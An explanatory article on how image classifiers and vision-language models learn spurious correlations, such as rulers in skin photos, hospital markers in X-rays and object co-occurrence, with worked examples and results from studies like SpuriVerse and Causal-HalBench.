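Skin doctors photograph moles and other lesions through a dermoscope, a lighted magnifier. Some photos include a ruler or surgical pen marks. Doctors presumably measure and mark a lesion more often when it worries them, so both tend to appear with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which networks used rulers as a cue for melanoma.

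The likely causal graph is a single chain:

- melanoma → suspicious appearance → doctor's concern → ruler or ink

Unlike a drain, a ruler doesn't affect the patient's risk. Its presence reflects a doctor's opinion, so a classifier that relies on it partly repeats that opinion and is a poor source of a second one. It can also raise a false alarm on a harmless mole with ink beside it, or give too low a score to a melanoma that nobody has suspected.

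Pen marks are easier to test than a drain because a doctor can photograph the same lesion with and without them. Winkler and colleagues did this in 2019 and found that the marks led a network to call more harmless lesions melanoma. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) uses their pictures to test a method for removing the bias. The pictures show 130 lesions, 23 malignant and 107 benign, each once with marks and once without. The set measures false alarms more precisely than missed cancers because one benign lesion changes the false-alarm rate by 0.9 percentage points, while one malignant lesion changes the detection rate by 4.3.

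*Skin Deep Unlearning* describes pasting a ruler onto the unmarked photos. Winkler and colleagues had already tested this method and found no statistically significant difference between pasted rulers and real ones.

Larger collections have lacked this kind of record. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) describes a review of every image in ISIC 2019, a widely used set of skin photos, in which reviewers outlined any black, purple, green, red or blue ink by hand. With the outlines, researchers can count how often ink appears with each diagnosis, or cover the ink and rerun a classifier. In some photos, though, covering the ink can hide part of the lesion, because the ink can lie on the lesion itself.

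### Asthma, a case without images

Past care can also distort the predictions of a model that uses only patient records. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described one such model, which predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. It rated asthma as lowering the risk of death because patients with asthma had received more intensive care.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that every pneumonia patient with asthma goes to intensive care, no other patient does, and intensive care cuts the risk of death by two-thirds:

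| Patients | Death rate in the records | Death rate without intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 5% | 15% |
| Without asthma | 10% | 10% |

The causal graph has two routes from asthma to death, with opposite effects:

- asthma → higher risk of death
- asthma → intensive care → lower risk of death

The model's prediction of 5% is correct for patients with asthma who get the usual care. But a hospital deciding who can go home needs their risk of death without intensive care, P(death | asthma, do(no intensive care)), which is 15%. Sending patients with asthma home because of their low scores would triple their death rate.

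More records from the same hospital would not correct the error, because none of them would show a patient with asthma who went without intensive care. Pearl's adjustment formula can't correct it either, since it requires a death rate for those patients. The doctors' reasons for giving the extra care are better evidence here than the data.

Removing the misleading item helps with a ruler but doesn't work for asthma. A classifier can still judge a mole from a photo if the ruler is covered. If developers delete asthma from the records, the model gives these patients a risk score closer to everyone else's 10%, which is still too low. Editing the drain out of an X-ray helps only partly, because the classifier has to look at the lung but the label "pneumothorax" still doesn't distinguish patients in danger from those already treated.

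### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

An X-ray also contains signs of where someone took it. Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and tested them at both places and on X-rays from Indiana. According to the labels, pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The table gives the AUC:

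| Trained on X-rays from | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

When the researchers pooled the test X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai, the network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931. This was far higher than its AUC at either hospital alone, because knowing which hospital an X-ray came from helps predict pneumonia in the pooled set. Ranking the X-rays only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

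That figure follows almost entirely from how many patients with and without pneumonia came from each hospital. About 92% of the pooled X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If each X-ray with pneumonia is paired with each one without, the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH in roughly 73% of pairs, and ranking by hospital puts them in the right order. In another 25%, both are from the same hospital, and a random guess is right half the time. This gives 0.73 + 0.25 / 2, or about 0.86.

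The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana therefore overstates how much ability the network lost. It did better in Indiana than either network trained at a single hospital, but the Indiana figures are imprecise because there were only 39 cases of pneumonia there.

In a cleaner experiment, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia. They changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

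| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, pooled test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more informative about the label, the pooled results improved and the Indiana results got worse. This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in performance at a new hospital, because the researchers set the rates themselves.

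The causal graph here has the same shape as in the worked example, with the hospital in the place of the document:

- hospital → how ill its patients are, and how it labels their X-rays
- hospital → how its X-rays look

Labelling contributed because the software for Mount Sinai counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Most of the hospital's X-rays also came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department.

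A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would still have left enough information to identify the hospital. The researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

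Training at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency X-rays from those taken on the wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they inspected the images manually.

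### COVID-19 X-rays from different sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive and negative examples from different places. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind. Its 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and its negative ones came from ChestX-ray14. Any systematic difference between the two sources could then separate sick from healthy patients perfectly:

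- COVID-19 label → source of the X-ray → markers, borders and the patient's position

The researchers who assembled the data created this link. It would not exist in a hospital that X-rayed all its patients the same way.

The networks performed well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Performance dropped by a similar amount when DeGrave and colleagues trained on the Spanish images and tested on the original sources, even though the Spanish images came from one region. Simpler models did no better. The drop also persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so different definitions of a positive case didn't explain it.

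Heatmaps often highlighted the left and right markers, and the researchers confirmed the markers' influence by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap raised the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image about a million-fold and cut the odds for the positive image to less than 1/200 of their original value. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's score more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score more.

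DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative model to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The model changed the markers and borders, but also how opaque the lungs looked, as COVID-19 does. The images therefore contained genuine signs of the disease that a network could learn.

The researchers conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. Half of the performance disappeared in new hospitals, and some of the rest could come from shortcuts that work everywhere, such as recognising the patient's sex. The second point is less certain, because they showed that networks can recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in new hospitals, but did not show how much their COVID-19 classifiers relied on either.

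External testing can fail to reveal that a model relies on clues common to many hospitals. A token used by one hospital stops working as a clue at the next, but doctors everywhere put drains in collapsed lungs and use portable machines for very ill patients. A model that relies on those signs could pass a test at ten new hospitals and still miss the patients it is meant to find.

Better data collection can prevent some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks to test whether individual image properties could separate positive from negative X-rays. It found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

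### Screening a dataset before training

Developers can look for possible shortcuts before they train a diagnostic model. Data AUDIT, a method by Pavlak and colleagues, scores each recorded attribute of the images, such as the presence of a ruler, on two properties. Drenkow and colleagues published a later version, G-AUDIT, in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026.

The first property, utility, is how much the attribute reveals about the label. The method measures it by mutual information, where H stands for uncertainty, A for the attribute and Y for the label:

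MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

In the 10,000 invented photos, the uncertainty about whether a photo is risky is 0.52 bits. Knowing whether the photo shows a face reduces it to 0.44 bits, and knowing whether it shows a document reduces it to 0.13 bits. The face has a utility of about 0.09 bits and the document about 0.40. Both utilities are above zero, so a person who understands the task still has to decide which object makes a photo risky.

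The second property, detectability, is how well a network can find the attribute in the image. An attribute with high utility does no harm if it leaves no trace in the picture. To measure detectability, the researchers train a network to predict the attribute. They divide the images into three parts and train three times, each time leaving out one part and predicting its attributes, so no prediction comes from a network that trained on that image. They then compare the prediction Â with the true attribute among images with the same label:

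CMI(Â; A | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y)

The comparison has to keep the label fixed because a network can otherwise seem to detect something that isn't visible in the images. Suppose 90% of malignant lesions and 10% of benign ones come from clinic B, and nothing in the photos shows which clinic they came from. A network that can recognise malignant lesions will name the right clinic for 90% of them just by answering "B" each time. But because its answer is the same for every malignant lesion, it reveals nothing about which of those lesions came from clinic B. Pavlak and colleagues confirmed this with an invented attribute never added to the images. Networks predicted it well above chance, but the conditional measure correctly showed no sign of it.

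They also planted real but often subtle changes, such as image compression, in skin photos and trained classifiers to recognise malignant lesions. To test whether the classifiers relied on a change, they then reversed its link with the label. The method detected the change in 32 of 36 trials. The other four used very mild compression, which barely affected the classifiers. Classifier performance fell more when utility was higher and, among changes of equal utility, when detectability was higher.

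The researchers then screened HAM10000, a set of skin photos from two sites. After removing repeated pictures of the same lesion, they had 7,387 images. They ranked the attributes in this order of concern:

1. the source of the photo
2. skin tone
3. rulers
4. marks in gentian violet, a purple ink

They left out age, sex and the lesion's location, which doctors legitimately use in diagnosis. The source scored higher than rulers and ink on both measures, although as far as they knew, nobody had previously reported it as a possible shortcut. This part of the study didn't test whether a diagnostic model relies on the source.

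The screening also covers only what somebody has recorded, so it would have missed the drains in ChestX-ray14 until a radiologist labelled them. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit that combines several shortcut detectors, has the same limitation. In a test on data that contained no shortcut, several of its detectors raised a false alarm every time. Its creators recommend using any such detector only together with others.

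### A controlled test on breast scans

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) tested how much detectability matters, using MRI scans of more than 900 patients with breast cancer. A network had to tell whether a single slice showed a tumour, so each patient could supply both positive and negative examples.

For each experiment, the researchers tied one feature completely to the label in the training and validation data. In one version, all slices with a tumour came from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla and all slices without one came from 3-tesla scanners. The test patients were a random selection without this link. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50:

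| Feature tied to the label | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None (largest training set) | 76% | 82% |
| Type of surgery | 70% | 74% |
| Menopause | 85% | 71% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Scanner's field strength | 99% | 52% |
| Image upside down or not | 100% | 52% |

All five features predicted the label perfectly in training, but they differed in how easily a network could detect them. A patient's type of surgery leaves little or no trace in an image, while the scanner affects all of it. The training sets also differed in size, from about 5,000 images for ethnicity to 24,000 for image direction, so the smaller differences in the table may have other causes. The two large failures are better established, because they recurred in ten repetitions with different patients and a vision transformer failed in the same way.

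People could not have found the scanner shortcut by looking at the images, because Won and colleagues report that 1.5-tesla and 3-tesla images are visually indistinguishable. They would not have suspected it from the validation score of 99% either.

The errors were also one-sided. When image direction was the shortcut, the network seems to have found only 4% of the test slices with a tumour, while correctly classifying all the slices without one. The paper labels these figures as predictive values, but in every row they average to the accuracy, as detection rates would in a balanced test set. The test slices apparently all faced the direction associated with "no tumour" in training, much as emergency patients all lack a drain.

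A random test set from ChestX-ray14 would not reveal the drain shortcut in the same way, because chest drains and pneumothorax also occur together in the test data. To find the shortcut, developers need to test the model on X-rays taken before treatment.

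## Vision-language models and co-occurring objects

A vision-language model learns from pictures paired with text, such as web photos with their captions. It can answer questions about a picture or sort pictures under labels it was not trained on. Its training data is far larger and more varied than Waterbirds or ChestX-ray14, so it should include plenty of skis without skiers. These models still make errors because certain objects usually appear together, though it is somewhat uncertain from published tests how often this happens.

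### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the standard example, and many newer models use it to process images. It has one network for pictures and one for text, and each outputs an embedding. Training is contrastive, which means that it raises the score of each picture with its own caption relative to its scores with other captions. For a batch of pictures, let s_ij be the score of picture i with caption j, based on how closely their embeddings point in the same direction. The loss for picture i is

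loss = −log[exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij)]

If a batch has four pairs and every score is equal, the loss is log 4, or 1.39. If the right caption scores 3 points higher than the other three, the loss falls to 0.14. A second term computes the same loss for each caption against all the pictures.

To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a short text for each label, such as "a photo of an albatross", and picks the label whose text CLIP scores as most similar to the image. Researchers call this zero-shot recognition because it needs no training on the labels.

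The contrastive loss doesn't require the network to recognise the object named in the caption. Suppose a photo shows skis on snow, and the other captions in the batch describe a kitchen, a cat and a street. The network can then pick the right caption from the snow alone. It needs the skis only when another caption in the batch also describes a snowy scene.

### How much more often than chance

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things appear together than chance predicts:

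PMI(x, z) = log[p(x, z) / (p(x) × p(z))]

PMI is zero if x and z are independent and positive if they tend to appear together. (The tests of object detectors measured the match between object and scene with a rescaled version of PMI.) Of the 10,000 invented photos, 10% show a document, 39.5% show a face and 9.5% show both. If documents and faces were independent, 3.95% would show both. They appear together 2.4 times as often as that, so their PMI is log 2.4, or 0.88.

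Contrastive training can absorb this quantity because of what the lowest possible loss requires. A sufficiently flexible network reaches that loss when its score for a picture and a caption equals, apart from a constant,

log[P(caption | picture) / P(caption)]

The best score is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the picture and the caption. Suppose the captions of the invented photos mention only whether there is an identity card, and the network can detect faces but not cards. The share of photos with a card is 24.1% when there is a face, 0.8% when there is none and 10% overall. The best score for the caption "identity card" is therefore 0.88 with a face and −2.49 without one. Adding a face raises the score by almost 3.4 points, although the network has no direct evidence of a card.

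As with standard training, the face affects the best score only because the network fails to detect some cards. If it detected every card, the best score for a photo with a card would be log(1/0.1), or 2.3, with or without a face.

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, make a stronger claim. They argue that the loss inherently entangles objects with their surroundings unless the data samples both uniformly. That seems too strong for a network that sees every object clearly, but it may describe real networks well. They split the embedding of a picture with object x and background z into parts:

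embedding = e(x) + e(z) + r(x, z) + remainder

The first two parts of the picture embedding come from the object alone and the background alone, and the third, r, comes from their combination. When an object and a background often appear together, training strengthens r and also moves the background's part closer to the text for the object. For example, the part for snow moves closer to the word "skis".

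An object in an unfamiliar place then gets only a small bonus from r, because the combination is new, while the background raises the score of whatever object usually appears there. Peng and colleagues also found that CLIP, when given only a background, gives scores to objects that aren't in the picture.

### Accuracy gaps that follow co-occurrence

Peng and colleagues tested CLIP on real photos from a version of COCO with equal numbers of women and men. They compared its accuracy for women and men in photos containing various objects. The accuracy gap correlated with how strongly each gender is associated with the object, as measured by PMI. They found similar pairings of gender and object in COCO and in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned pictures that developers use to train open versions of CLIP.

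We would expect this result if CLIP had learned the pairings from its training data. But the comparison, like the bias ratio for skis and skateboards, uses existing photos, which may also differ in other ways.

Peng and colleagues also propose a fix that needs no retraining. It uses CLIP's scores to estimate which small squares of the picture show an object and which show background. It then uses the background squares to estimate what CLIP's output would be if the object were missing, and subtracts that from the original output. It also combines the object's squares with other backgrounds and averages the results. This raised both average and worst-group accuracy on several datasets where context matters.

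The repair depends on CLIP to separate the object from the background, so it could make the same error it is meant to correct. If CLIP gives a square of plain snow a high score for "skis", the method counts that square as part of the skis. Like the method that subtracted concepts from private photos, it edits embeddings, and the edited embeddings may not match any real picture.

### Collecting spurious correlations from real errors

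CLIP only scores pictures against texts. Larger vision-language models, such as GPT-4o, produce text of their own and can answer questions. Their training data is too large for anyone to list every spurious feature in it, so Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from the models' mistakes:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from four existing benchmarks. It got 11,225 wrong.
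2. They asked GPT-4o whether a spurious correlation could explain each error, and if so which feature was to blame. This left 1,717 questions. Human reviewers accepted 194 of them and corrected the suggested features where necessary.
3. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the spurious feature and one without it. For example, the weather might be sunny in both scenes, but in one of them a person carries an umbrella.
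4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description, and people checked them.
5. The researchers kept a question if the spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in at least one of three models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max.

The result, SpuriVerse, has 124 spurious correlations. Each comes with its original question and the ten generated pictures that contain the misleading feature.

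With only ten pictures of each kind, some questions could pass the last step by luck. A model with 70% accuracy on both kinds would show a gap of 30 points or more about 11% of the time. With three models, up to 30% of questions could pass this way, but 64% passed, so luck can't explain most of the passes.

Object co-occurrence accounts for 41 of the correlations in the collection (33.1%). In one example, a model says that a person is skiing when they are only walking with ski poles. The largest category (37.1%) is "visual predominance", in which the most conspicuous thing in the picture misleads the model. For instance, a model asked about someone sitting in a corner answers about the person jumping in the middle. Other categories fit the term "spurious correlation" less well. A model that mistakes a mannequin for a real person is confusing things that look alike, as were the models that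 gave high privacy scores to objects resembling credit cards.

### How the models scored

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the original questions, the generated pictures with the spurious feature, and ordinary questions drawn at random from the same benchmarks. The table gives the accuracy of eight of them:

| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
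| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The other seven models scored between 15.3% and 33.9% on the original questions, so all 15 did worse than random guessing.

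That result is less alarming than it looks because the original questions are ones that GPT-4o had already answered wrongly. Its 15.3% therefore shows only how often it changed its answer the second time. The other models' errors weren't used to select the questions, but each question has a wrong answer that had already misled one strong model, and models with similar training are likely to make similar mistakes.

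The comparison with ordinary questions doesn't isolate the spurious feature either, because the two sets of questions differ in other ways. The generated pairs isolate it better, since they keep the question and answer the same. But Yang and colleagues used those pairs to select the correlations, so the effect they show is probably somewhat inflated too.

Asking the models to reason step by step barely helped Llama or Qwen, though it raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 25.0%. Telling the models to describe any spurious features first and then answer without relying on them worked better. With this prompt, GPT-4o reached 41.9%, Llama 50.0% and a smaller Qwen model 51.6%, while accuracy on ordinary questions changed by no more than two points. Yang and colleagues still doubt that prompting can solve the problem, since the best of these scores is only 11 points above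 guessing.

### Training on misleading pictures

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on new examples. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on some of the 124 correlations and tested them on others, so that the models couldn't succeed by memorising particular features. In the table, "misleading" refers to the original questions from the correlations held back for testing.

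| Fine-tuned on | Llama, misleading | Llama, ordinary | Qwen, misleading | Qwen, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original misleading questions | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated misleading pictures | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

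Fine-tuning on the generated pictures roughly doubled the models' accuracy on kinds of misleading feature that weren't in the fine-tuning data. The test set has only about 25 original questions, so each is worth about four percentage points, but gains of around 40 points are too large to dismiss.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 to 17 points, which they take as a sign that the models normally depend on shortcuts. Another explanation is that the models learned a new shortcut. Every generated picture in the training set contained a misleading feature, so a model could do well by avoiding the obvious answer. Training a document classifier only on cards without a face would carry a similar risk, because the model might learn that the absence of a face indicates a document.

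Adding ordinary questions to the training set reduced the loss, as this explanation predicts, and also reduced the gain. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common misleading pictures are. Qwen gained 43.2 points on misleading questions and lost 14.0 on ordinary ones, so its average accuracy would improve only if misleading questions made up at least a quarter of the total:

14.0 / (43.2 + 14.0) = 24%

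Reviewers accepted about one question in 290 in the original search. That is a low estimate because it leaves out any correlation that misled other models but not GPT-4o. Even so, this kind of fine-tuning would probably make Qwen worse at everyday questions. It could still make sense where errors on misleading pictures do much more harm than errors on ordinary ones.

### Replacing the skier with a bear

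SpuriVerse generates whole scenes, so its paired pictures can differ in more than the spurious feature. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed one object in a real photo and left the rest as it was. They wanted to know how much co-occurrence contributes to object hallucination, in which a model reports an object that isn't there or overlooks one that is.

In a COCO photo of a person on skis, for example, the person could be the object to replace. The researchers pick another object in the photo that often appears with people, here the skis, and list objects that rarely appear with skis. Gemini chooses one from the list that would fit the space, such as a bear, and describes the new scene. One program then outlines the person, and another paints a bear into a slightly enlarged version of that outline. After removing poor results by hand, the researchers had 757 original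 photos, 1,387 edited ones and 9,709 yes-or-no questions.

They used three measures:

- **Companion lost:** how far accuracy falls on "Are there skis in this image?" once the person is gone. The answer is still yes.
- **False companion:** how far accuracy rises on questions about absent objects that usually go with a person, such as a backpack. If removing the person makes a model less likely to report a backpack, the person had been causing false reports.
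- **Replacement missed:** how often the model fails to report the bear.

In Pearl's terms, the first two estimate the effect of an intervention on the picture. The table gives the results for all nine models, in percentage points for the first two measures:

| Model | Companion lost | False companion | Replacement missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.1 | 0.3 | 21.4% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 5.4 | 10.2 | 7.4% |
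| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 4.5 | 1.1 | 6.8% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 3.8 | 0.3 | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 1.5 | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.6 | 0.2 | 14.4% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 14.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 2.8 | 7.1 | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.8 | 0.5 | 27.3% |

On the first two measures, every model changed in the direction that co-occurrence predicts. The drops in the first column are modest compared with the object detectors' losses in unfamiliar scenes, though Xu and colleagues describe most of these drops as high. GPT-4o, for instance, recognised 79.1% of the companions before the edit and 75.5% after it.

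Some of the drop could also come from the editing. The enlarged outline may cover part of the skis, and the painted area may look odd. Xu and colleagues checked the edits with CLIP, which matched the painted area to the new object better than to the old one, but this is only weak evidence that the skis were intact. A useful control would replace the person with a different person, using the same program. If accuracy on the skis fell just as much, co-occurrence would not be the cause.

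The third measure is harder to interpret because it has no comparison. A model that misses the bear may be relying on context, or it may be bad at finding bears anywhere. Qwen2.5-VL missed 30% of the companion objects even in the unedited photos, and it correctly answered "no" for 97.6% of the absent ones. It seems to answer "no" readily, which would explain most of its missed replacements. Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL may be more susceptible to spurious correlations because they train on more data, but this result only weakly supports that.

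Seven of the models also generated a brief description of each picture. The share of descriptions mentioning an object that wasn't there was 7 to 11 percentage points higher for the edited photos than for the whole collection. For Qwen2.5-VL, it was 54.7% for the edited photos and 44.1% for the whole collection.

### Newer models

SpuriVerse and Causal-HalBench tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do, but research from 2026 still reports the problem. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) used PMI to choose absent objects that would be plausible in each picture. Models were accurate about objects that were present and about absent objects chosen at random, but less accurate about the plausible absent ones. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) names the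 pairing of objects with backgrounds as an important cause of hallucinated objects and proposes making models unlearn it. According to *SPELUNKA* (2026), it is still hard to find out which spurious correlations a model has learned because nobody knows all of them in advance.

One recent result may involve a similar error with buildings. In Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), researchers asked models to mark military targets in real satellite images of an area in Iran where a school stands next to a military compound. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials, while OpenAI's models never marked it in the same test. A trial counted if a box covered the school or a point fell within its outline, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's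 Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Claude may have marked the school because it was near the compound, since buildings beside a military compound often belong to it. The satellite models that judged buildings by their neighbours made the same kind of mistake. But Claude may instead have failed to recognise the building as a school, or drawn too large a box around the compound. Repeating the trials with the compound edited out and the school unchanged would test whether proximity was the cause.

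### When the measured bias comes from the background

Spurious features can also mislead the people who test a model. To measure gender bias, researchers often show a model photos of women and men and ask a question unrelated to gender, such as "Can this person become a teacher?" One common measure, YGap, is the share of photos of men that get a "yes" minus the share of photos of women that do.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that a model ignores gender completely. Asked whether a person could become a chef, it answers "yes" for 80% of people in kitchens and 40% of people elsewhere. Half of the women in the test photos are in kitchens, but only a fifth of the men:

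Women: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%

Men: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%

YGap is −12 points, which looks like a bias in favour of women, but it would be zero if equal shares of women and men were in kitchens.

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with four widely used photo collections. The researchers first trained classifiers to guess a person's gender from only one aspect of the photo, using data with equal numbers of women and men. Classifiers given a list of the objects in the photo were right 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the collection. Accuracy was 58% to 66% for classifiers given the background with the person blacked out, and 56% to 68% for those given a tiny version of the photo that kept little more than its colours. Classifiers given only the lighting were close to random guessing in three of the four collections.

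They then changed these features slightly and measured bias again. Covering 10% of the objects changed Qwen2-VL's YGap by 41% on one collection and InternVL2.5's by 49% on another. Weakly blurring the background changed LLaVA-OneVision's YGap by 166%. CLIP models were tested on how evenly their search results divide between women and men, and a weak blur changed this measure by up to 43%. Changes in lighting usually had little effect, which fits lighting's weak link with gender.

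The largest percentages should be treated with some caution because they are relative to the original gap. If YGap is one percentage point, a shift of 1.66 points counts as a change of 166%. The researchers excluded gaps below half a point, but small gaps can still be unstable. On one collection, Qwen2-VL's YGap changed by 41% when a tenth of the objects were covered, 2% when a fifth were covered and 69% when three-tenths were covered. A steady dependence on objects would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The measure also ignores direction, so a change of 166% could mean that the gap grew to 2.7 times its original size or reversed.

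Small edits to images can change which model appears fairest. In one collection, covering some objects moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased of the generative models to the second most biased.

Because nobody can balance every object, colour and background, Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting each bias score together with how much it changes under such edits. They would consider a model with a YGap of 0.05 that changes by 10% more reliably unbiased than one with a YGap of 0.03 that changes by 50%. They also suggest a combined score:

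bias × (1 + α × change)

Here α sets how much stability counts. With the changes written as 0.1 and 0.5 and α set to 1, the two models score 0.055 and 0.045, so the formula ranks the second model higher. The researchers prefer the first model, which ranks higher only if α is above 2.

A gap between a model's answers for women and men can still matter to the people in the photos when it comes from the background. If women appear in kitchens more often, the hypothetical model will keep giving them different answers from men. A developer who attributed this gap to gender and trained the model to ignore gender would change nothing, because the model already ignores it. The gap would close only if the model stopped treating a kitchen as evidence that someone could become a chef.
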